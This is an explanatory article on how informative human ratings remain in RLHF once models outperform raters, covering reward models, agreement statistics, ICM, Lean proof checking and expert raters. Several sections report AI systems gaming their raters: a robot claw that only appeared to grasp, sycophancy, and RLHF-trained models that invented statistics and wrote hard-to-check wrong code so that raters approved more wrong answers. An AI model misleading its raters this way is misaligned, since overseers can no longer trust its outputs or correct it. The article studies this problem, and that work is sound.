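# Which human judgments stay informative as feedback once AI models outperform their raters

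## What does a human rating tell a model in training?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes them good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions, so developers train them further, partly using human judgments of their answers. Paid raters (also called annotators or labelers) score an answer or pick the better of two. The standard way to train a model on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

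Training on human ratings relies on the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This advantage weakens once a model can produce code, proofs or diagnoses that its rater cannot check. Some human judgments then stop separating good answers from bad ones, while others, such as whether the rater enjoyed a story, seem to stay just as informative. The difference comes from what happens to a rating after the rater gives it.

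### From a choice to a reward

RLHF has three steps in Lambert's account. Developers first teach the model to respond to questions by training it on worked examples. Next, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice before using them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to predict which answer a rater would pick. In the last step, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them in the rater's place, and the training algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

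The reward model usually follows a statistical model of paired comparisons called Bradley–Terry. It gives each answer a single number r, its score, and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the rater is equally likely to choose either. If response A scores one point higher, its predicted chance of being chosen is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Developers fit the scores by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, averaged over all comparisons. This penalises confident wrong predictions the most.

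The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the rater has said only which is less bad.

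Early work applied the method to tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. According to the accompanying paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), raters of the simulated robots were instructed to "select the one in which better things happen" and to go only by what they had seen in the clip.

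### Training follows approval

A clip of a backflip shows a rater nearly everything they need to judge it, but this wasn't true of another of the 2017 tasks, in which a robot claw had to grasp an object. Raters watched on a screen from a single camera angle, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, adds that the system never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle objects. The raters followed their instructions and approved of what looked like grasping, and the training algorithm had no other information about what grasping was.

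OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. It is harder to see what to add to a proof to help a rater judge it. The skill gap is the amount by which a model exceeds its rater at the task in question. Like the people watching the claw, a rater who is less skilled than the model can't see everything needed to judge its work, but this rater lacks knowledge, which added lines can't supply.

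The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for correctness. The learned score represents whatever features of the answer the rater was using, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, and these may be poor ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives length as an example. Raters who are tired or find an answer hard to evaluate may favor longer answers. The reward model learns this correlation, and training then exploits it. Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

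Raters who are less skilled than the model mark down correct answers that they cannot follow and mark up wrong answers that look convincing, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) observes. The training algorithm treats these mistaken preferences like any others. Rewarding approval works as well as rewarding correctness as long as the two go together. When they differ, training pushes the model toward approval, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) names misleading information and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) as typical results.

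Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the difficulty of rating models that outperform their raters to a yes-or-no classification problem in which a true label exists but nobody supplies it. In mid-2024, Leike thought people could usually still tell good chatbot answers from bad ones, but expected that to end.

### How much an approval is worth

A human rating can be analyzed like a medical diagnostic test, which also gives a yes-or-no verdict about a hidden fact. According to *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020), a test provides information whenever the probability of disease after the result differs from the probability before it. Similarly, a rating is informative if it changes the probability that the answer has the property developers want the rating to measure (the target).

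Raters approve some share of correct answers (the true positive rate) and some share of wrong answers (the false positive rate). The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of an approval. The odds that an answer is correct after an approval equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, so the odds that an answer is correct are 7 to 3. If raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio for an approval is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Approval therefore raises the odds to 10.5 to 1, a 91% chance that the answer is correct. If the wrong answers became more convincing and nothing else changed, raters would approve more of them, and that chance would fall.

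| Wrong answers approved | All answers approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance that an approved answer is correct | Information per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 4.5 | 91% | 0.35 bits |
| 60% | 81% | 1.5 | 78% | 0.08 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 70% | 0 bits |

When the false positive rate reaches 90%, the rating is uninformative, because an approved answer is only as likely to be correct as an unrated one. Meanwhile, the overall approval rate has risen from 69% to 90%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would think the model had improved.

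The last column gives the mutual information between correctness C and the rating R, which is the average amount by which a rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct:

I(C; R) = Σ p(c, r) log₂ [ p(c, r) / (p(c) p(r)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of correct or wrong with approved or rejected. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so the more discerning raters remove about two fifths of it, the more easily convinced ones remove less than a tenth, and a perfect rater would remove all of it. Even that gives a model little to learn from because, as *STRIDE* (2026) notes, a yes-or-no reward never carries more than one bit, and it doesn't show where in the answer the mistake was. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) builds a general theory on the same idea, modeling the person giving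 feedback as a communication channel of limited capacity between what people want and what they report.

Mutual information doesn't show whether approval makes an answer more or less likely to be correct, but training depends on this. For example, raters might approve only half of the correct answers, because they cannot follow the rest, and 70% of the wrong ones, because those read smoothly. If 70% of all answers are correct, an approval lowers the chance that an answer is correct to about 63%. The rating still carries about 0.03 bits of information, and an analyst who knew about the inversion could use it by treating approval as evidence against an answer. But a training algorithm that makes approved answers more likely will make the model worse.

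In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how the share of wrong answers changes when training scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The direction depends on Youden's index J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero, while at zero the model drifts. The researchers also trained a small language model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted pass-or-fail rewards, and its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

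In the theory, rating errors only slow training down, which is more reassuring than the table. The raters who approve 60% of wrong answers have a J of 0.3, and they would still bring the model to the same final accuracy as perfect raters. At a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps as with perfect raters.

The reassurance depends on J staying constant and on an average being the right measure. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that both approval rates may drift as the model and its grader change together. With human raters, there is a particular reason to expect drift for the worse, since a model that gets better at the task can also get better at making errors its raters miss.

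*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory's prediction about averages on programming tasks whose automatic checks were too lenient but still separated right from wrong overall. Wrong solutions did not multiply, as the theory predicts when J is positive. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the lenient checks went to code with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable subset of tasks. Both experiments used automatic graders, but the same concern applies to human raters, who also judge some questions well and others very badly. A positive average J can hide a subject in which J is already negative.

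J also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, although their effects differ. Strict raters who approve 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones have the same J of 0.3 as the raters in the middle row of the table. They reject more correct answers, but an answer they approve has a 90% chance of being correct, against 78% for the middle-row raters. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that in training, too, false positives generally do more damage than false negatives.

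### Raters can agree and all be wrong

All these calculations assume that someone knows which answers are correct. Developers who need raters usually do not, so they tend to check whether the raters agree instead. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a fundamental assumption of annotation work is that data are reliable when several annotators agree on the labels. In the survey *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), 52% of publications involving human annotators reported a measure of agreement, mostly to show the quality of the finished dataset.

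The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. If p(o) is the share of items on which they agree and p(e) the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict, then

kappa = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values above 0.6 generally count as acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong. The guide also gives a version for more than two raters, called Fleiss' kappa.

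When one verdict dominates, the correction for chance can make kappa low even though raters usually agree. Suppose two raters each approve 90 answers out of 100 and give the same verdict on 90 of them. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, so their kappa is only 0.44. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports a real case in which annotators agreed on 95% of items but kappa still indicated only moderate agreement. If nearly all of a model's answers look good, their ratings will be similarly lopsided, and a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless.

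A high kappa can mislead more seriously. Suppose two raters each judge ten answers to questions in organic chemistry, a subject neither has studied. Five answers are wrong but clear and confident, and the other five are correct but hard to follow. Both raters approve the clear five and reject the rest. They agree on every item, where chance would give agreement on half, so kappa is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, its maximum, even though both raters are wrong about all ten answers. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so kappa cannot reveal these errors. *DiPietro-Hazari Kappa* (2022) raises the same problem with checking labels suggested by a program, since annotators can score high even if they all reject every suggestion. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022), a review of the medical literature, treats a test's accuracy and the agreement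 between its readers as separate measurements.

Hiring more raters does not solve this. If three raters make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, a false positive rate of 20% drops to about 10%, and the chance that an approved answer is correct rises from 91% to 96%. But if each rater's false positive rate is 60%, the majority approves 65% of the wrong answers, and an approved answer has a 78% chance of being correct, the same as with one rater. Raters who lack the same knowledge also seldom make independent mistakes, because the same fluent wrong answer is likely to fool all of them.

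### Evidence, or the last word

So far we have treated the rater as a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. Whether a proof is valid or a drug dose is safe does not depend on what any rater thinks. A rating is evidence about that fact, and how informative it is depends on how well the rater can detect the fact. If the model is far more skilled than the rater, the rating can become uninformative.

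Other ratings report the rater's own experience or settle a matter by choice, and they keep their authority even when the model is more skilled than the rater. If a developer wants to know whether a reader enjoyed a story, the reader's answer reports exactly that. The model may know far more than the reader about plot and prose rhythm, but it cannot show that the reader was mistaken about having been bored. When someone asks for help with a wedding speech and picks the second draft, that draft becomes the speech, and there was no earlier fact for the choice to get right or wrong.

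This protection covers little besides the skill gap. A report can also mislead because the person has no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common in feedback data, where people often make up an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. When they filtered out the annotators who answered most inconsistently, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

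Low agreement between raters (a low kappa) on chemistry questions means that somebody is wrong, but two people who laugh at different jokes may both be reporting their reactions accurately. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, which sorts annotation by the annotators' role, Coyne (2026) considers agreement an unsuitable check on such reports of personal reactions.

In practice, ratings mix these roles. A rater may prefer one of two medical answers both because its tone seemed kinder, which is a report of the rater's own reaction, and because it seemed more accurate, which is evidence about the answer, though perhaps poor evidence. The Bradley–Terry model turns that single choice into a difference between two scores, and nobody can tell from the difference how much came from tone and how much from a mistaken belief about medicine.

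The judgments that developers collect can be evidence about something outside the rater, reports of the rater's reaction, or both. A verdict that an answer is correct is evidence, while a verdict that it is plausible reports how the answer strikes the rater and becomes evidence when developers use it as a stand-in for correctness. Preferences between answers mix the two in proportions that nobody records. Judgments of taste, such as which of two poems is better, may be more than reports, depending on whose taste should count and whether practised readers notice things that others miss. Judgments about values, such as whether an answer is offensive, might describe a community's standards, help to set them, or aim at a moral truth that no community decides. A user who followed a model's advice can say whether the rash cleared up or the program ran, which is a kind of evidence the model did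 not have when it wrote the answer.

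## What happens to ratings of correctness when the model knows more than the rater?

A rater who cannot check an answer can still judge how plausible it seems. Fluent prose, a confident conclusion and signs of rigor, such as figures, quotations and orderly steps, all make an answer seem more plausible. Plausibility is decent evidence of correctness if only someone who understood the subject could have written a plausible answer, but a language model can learn to write one without that understanding.

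*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) was the first direct test of whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

### How RLHF changed what raters approved

The researchers needed tasks where they knew the correct answers and the raters did not. One was QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the right one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

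The raters had relevant experience. For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

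Training used three different rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and another on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming problems, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Passing those two tests correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

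| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

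Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 points in the top row and 18.3 in the bottom row. That rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase did not come from the trained model failing on trickier questions.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If half of the model's answers were correct, this error rate would give a Youden's index J of 1 − 2 × 0.585 = −0.17, down from 0.14 before training. With a negative J, further training on the raters' verdicts would make wrong answers more common, as explained in the previous section.

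Raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs than the untrained model's, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the first test its rater wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

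Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made models mislead raters more.

### What the re-examination left standing

At ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original paper's code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original paper's claim.

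The reading questions had the worst problems. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could not reward an answer for being correct. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, which in almost nine cases out of ten did not contain enough to settle the question. Under these conditions, training could make the model's answers sound right but could not teach it to answer correctly.

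The corrected experiment used the reward model built from general chatbot preferences and gave both models the whole passage. The researchers also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When the researchers hid most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the original model did not become more accurate, but it may not fully explain why that model learned to mislead.

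Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage to imitate a judge who doesn't have time to read a long article. The published paper did not mention this choice.

The human measurements still stand. People with a few minutes per answer approved many more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues neither reran that part nor disputed it. They also did not correct the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, though they found that the training code had cut off about a third of the programming problems. Their findings do undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces the effect. A reward model without access to the passage is a fair imitation of a rater judging a proof far beyond them, since in both cases nothing ties approval to correctness, but it is a poor imitation of a rater who can check most of what they read. The experiment is therefore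 better evidence about what a wide skill gap would do than about how wide the gap was in 2024.

### When errors become rare

A rater's objections can lose most of their value as a model's errors become rarer, even if the rater stays just as skilled and wrong answers get no more convincing. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A rater flags 16 of the wrong answers and 98 of the 980 correct ones. Only 16 of the 114 flagged answers, or 14%, are actually wrong.

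The rater in the top row of the previous section's table approved 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 30% of the answers were wrong. As the model improves, the same rater has fewer errors to find and more correct answers they can mistakenly flag.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Information per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
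| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 0.35 bits |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 0.16 bits |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.04 bits |

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.8/0.1 = 8 in every row. In the last row those odds start at 20 to 980, so a flag raises them only to 160 to 980, and most flagged answers are still correct. The rater's approvals look excellent, because 882 of the 886 approved answers are correct. Raw accuracy doesn't show how informative the rater is here, since this rater gives the right verdict on 89.8% of the answers, while someone who approved everything without reading would score 98%.

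Anyone acting on the flags must check about seven to find each real error. A second rater of equal skill could check the 114 flagged answers. If the two raters made mistakes independently, the answers they both flagged would include about 13 wrong and 10 correct ones. More than half of these flags would be right, but requiring both raters to flag an answer would miss 7 of the 20 errors. In practice, the raters would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make the gain smaller.

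The effect on training is milder. The rater's J is 0.7 in every row, and in Rad and colleagues' theory, training moves the model in the right direction whenever J is positive.

But the rater probably won't keep catching the same share of errors. Training on a rater's verdicts removes the errors the rater notices, and the ones that remain are likely to be those the rater is worst at catching. If the rater flagged only 2 of the last 20 wrong answers, along with the same 98 correct ones, 2% of the flags would be right, which is no better than picking answers at random.

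### Labels from the model itself

If human verdicts on correctness are the weak point, a developer might try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts from a pretrained model, one that has had no training on human ratings, and a pile of unlabeled claims, such as "this solution is correct". The algorithm then searches for the set of true-or-false labels that the model finds most coherent. A set of labels D has the score

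U(D) = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is highest when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. The number α sets the weight of this sum relative to the penalty for simple contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one math problem as true. Without the penalty, the search could label every claim "true", which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

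The paper illustrates the score with two pairs of opposite claims. In the first pair, one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the other is that lying is more harmless than honesty. The second pair compares writing correct code with cheating on tests in the same way. The penalty allows only one claim in each pair to be labeled true. The model can then predict the labels from one another most easily when honesty and correct code are both labeled more harmless. The search doesn't provide this answer, but the model has already learned a concept of harmlessness from human writing.

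No computer could try every possible labeling of a thousand claims, so ICM works step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a handful of claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds likeliest in light of the existing ones.
3. It repairs any contradictions this has caused, changing older labels if that raises the score.
4. It keeps the result if the score went up. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse result too, which helps it recover from a bad start.
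5. It returns to step 2, and can revisit claims that it has already labeled.

Training on ICM's labels worked nearly as well as training on gold labels, which are known to be correct. Accuracy at judging solutions to school math problems was 77.0% with ICM's labels and 78.1% with gold labels. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it was 90.9% with ICM's labels and 92.0% with gold labels. Models far outperform people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. On that task, five human annotators were 60% accurate, and the model was about 80% accurate with either set of labels.

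After learning from its own ICM labels, the model also picked the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers more accurately than after learning from single crowdsourced raters, by 68.0% to 65.5%. The "correct" answer was the one most of four human raters had preferred, so these scores measure how well the model predicted a human majority.

In the largest test, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built on ICM's labels and the other with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A third reward model scored both versions, so even this comparison did not rest on checking their answers. Their average scores were about the same, but the ICM version scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. The researchers suspect it scored lower there because the human labels for those subjects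 were of higher quality. At least in 2025, good human labels still led to higher scores in the subjects where correctness is most clear-cut.

ICM can only bring out concepts that the pretrained model already has. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because it had no way to learn this person's preference. Anthropic also reports that the method fails on long inputs because it needs many examples in the prompt at once. People still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

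*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from running the published code with the original settings. On the chatbot answers, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had worked through 256 examples. A developer who knew the correct answers could have stopped the program at the peak, but would have had no need for ICM's labels.

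Much simpler methods did almost as well as gold labels on some of the same data. For the math solutions and chatbot answers, training on the model's first guesses with the contradictions removed came close. Shrivastava and colleagues also suspect that part of the TruthfulQA result leaked from the answer key, because the consistency rule for that dataset used information about which responses shared the same true label. With more than ten times as much data, gold labels gained about ten points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing. The team did not test ICM at that size.

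*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that favoring labels that are coherent according to a pretrained model is, in a worst-case sense, the best of all rules that favor labelings with short descriptions. But a false belief can also be coherent, especially if many people share it and it appears often in the model's training data.

Related tests show how easily a model can settle on something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests a range of methods that use either no labels or labels only for easier tasks. It does not test ICM, but it includes a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two math solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the task was to identify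 which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

Rare errors caused trouble here too. When 99% of the computer commands in the training data were safe, most methods were poor at telling malicious commands from safe ones. Only a method that had learned from a separate set of easy, labeled examples did well, and only with the larger of two models. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with.

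### When a machine checks the proof

In mathematics, proof-checking software can replace correctness ratings without relying on a rater's skill or a model's judgment of what is true. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code. The software accepts the proof, however long or difficult, only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results.

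On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. An internal Claude model had found and written the proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the written proof is 70 pages long, that the Lean version is roughly 73,000 lines, and that no mathematician had checked the proof before its release. OpenAI released a separate proof the same day.

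The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but only the determinant puts a minus sign on some of them. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. The new theorem is that no fixed power is enough for the permanent.

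As a rater, Lean has a false positive rate close to zero, but it can't confirm a correct argument until someone has translated it into code. Mathematicians have begun to wait for Lean checks before releasing results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result on fluid equations in September 2026 because the Lean check had not finished. Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, but the computer scientist Bill Gasarch worries more about the translation. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he warns that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one intended.

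Someone therefore has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement true but easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

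Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in the autumn of 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare two statements without following the proof, so this judgment stays reliable across a much wider skill gap than a verdict on the proof. But it has limits when a statement depends on many definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to the Xena post, nobody is known to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement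 is right is that Lean accepted a proof of it, presumably because most errors in the definitions would have made the theorem false.

Readers also have to judge whether they can learn anything from a proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for years. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she describes OpenAI's Lean-checked proof of it as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The Lean check doesn't undermine her complaint, because she was reporting on her own attempt to read the paper.

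Proof checkers also don't judge whether a theorem matters. The day after Anthropic's release, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP, for now, "the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow had predicted in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that referees would spend less effort checking proofs and more deciding whether a theorem deserved publication. Hiring committees may make a similar shift. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) quotes guidelines from a group of theorists who would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

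A judgment of importance is partly a forecast. Fortnow thinks the new proof supplies no technique for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Later work could disprove this, and a model might eventually make such predictions better than any mathematician. But the theorem also matters because people wanted to know the answer. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that complexity theorists have treated the conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. A model could predict that some other question would be more fruitful, but they would still have to decide whether fruitfulness was what they wanted.

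## Do expert raters keep the signal that ordinary raters lose?

The raters who approved so many wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments were mostly teachers, writers and students with a few minutes per answer. The obvious remedy is to hire specialists and give them more time. A chemist is harder to fool with a clearly written, confident answer that gets organic chemistry wrong than someone who never studied it. But experts judge some things well and others hardly better than chance, a difference psychologists were studying long before chatbots had expert raters.

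### When expertise is reliable

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on when expert judgment is reliable. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that experts do best when they can break a problem into parts, check the result against a verifiable standard and get regular feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein similarly held in 2009 that an expert's intuition is valid if the field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice, with feedback, at learning them. Long-range political prediction lacks these properties, and Philip Tetlock's 2005 work showed that experts do poorly at it.

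Feedback matters because it shows experts which cues mislead them. A programmer who approves a faulty change may hear about it within days, but an analyst who predicts a country's politics twenty years ahead will learn the result too late to correct the habit behind any mistake.

With practice, experts also learn to look at different features of a problem. In an example from Goldfarb and colleagues, a novice might judge an AI answer about a medical condition by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right and whether its confidence fits the evidence. (This may not apply to fiction, since expert and general readers can want different things from a story.) But experts have learned mostly from feedback on human work. A doctor who has learned to trust well-organized, confident notes from junior colleagues may need to unlearn the habit when a model writes them.

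Experts judge better when they use structured methods. Paul Meehl in 1954, and several meta-analyses since, found that simple mechanical rules often beat clinicians who rely on unstructured judgment. Tetlock later found that forecasters who used structured methods and regularly checked their calibration did much better than unstructured experts. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that experts should put their reasoning into written standards. Two experts applied such standards to AI-written news, and their agreement was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the quality of sources and 0.72 on neutrality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa on which 1 is also perfect). Forum AI, the organization behind the paper, builds such evaluations, so it has a stake in the result. It also revised its standards wherever experts kept disagreeing, which makes a standard easier to apply but not necessarily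 more accurate.

It is harder to show that better-prepared raters are right more often, as an early comparison illustrates. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave two groups the same 209 pairs of model answers. The group the paper calls experts were highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of annotation training, not specialists in the subjects. The other group came from the general public. Each group marked one answer as better or called the pair equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs, or 77% excluding ties, and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. In most of their disagreements, one group preferred an answer and the other called the pair equal.

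These figures don't show which group was right. The researchers also compared both groups' choices with GPT-4's, but on only 85 pairs, picked mainly because the two groups had disagreed. GPT-4 agreed with the trained raters on 64% of these pairs and with the public on 44%. That doesn't establish that the trained raters were right, because a model and a trained annotator may simply like the same kind of answer. The paper also compares the 64% with the 70% to suggest that AI raters match experts less well than human raters do, but the way the 85 pairs were selected makes that comparison invalid.

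### An hour for each comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on paid professional work, using members of each profession to write the tasks and judge the results. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They could read the request and all its reference files, and they spent over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

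Under these conditions, two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader trained to imitate the experts' comparisons agreed with them 66% of the time.

A simple model gives a sense of what these percentages might mean. Suppose every comparison has one right verdict and no ties, and each expert reaches it with the same probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

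a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, which gives a ≈ 0.82

Each expert would then be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92% of the time. The automated grader would be right about 75% of the time, which is about seven points below a single expert, compared with a five-point gap in agreement. But if the experts share blind spots, all these estimates are too high.

The assumption of one right verdict is also doubtful here. Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders often weighed style, formatting and aesthetics as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the human expert's or better. It stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A grader who cared only about correct calculations might have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

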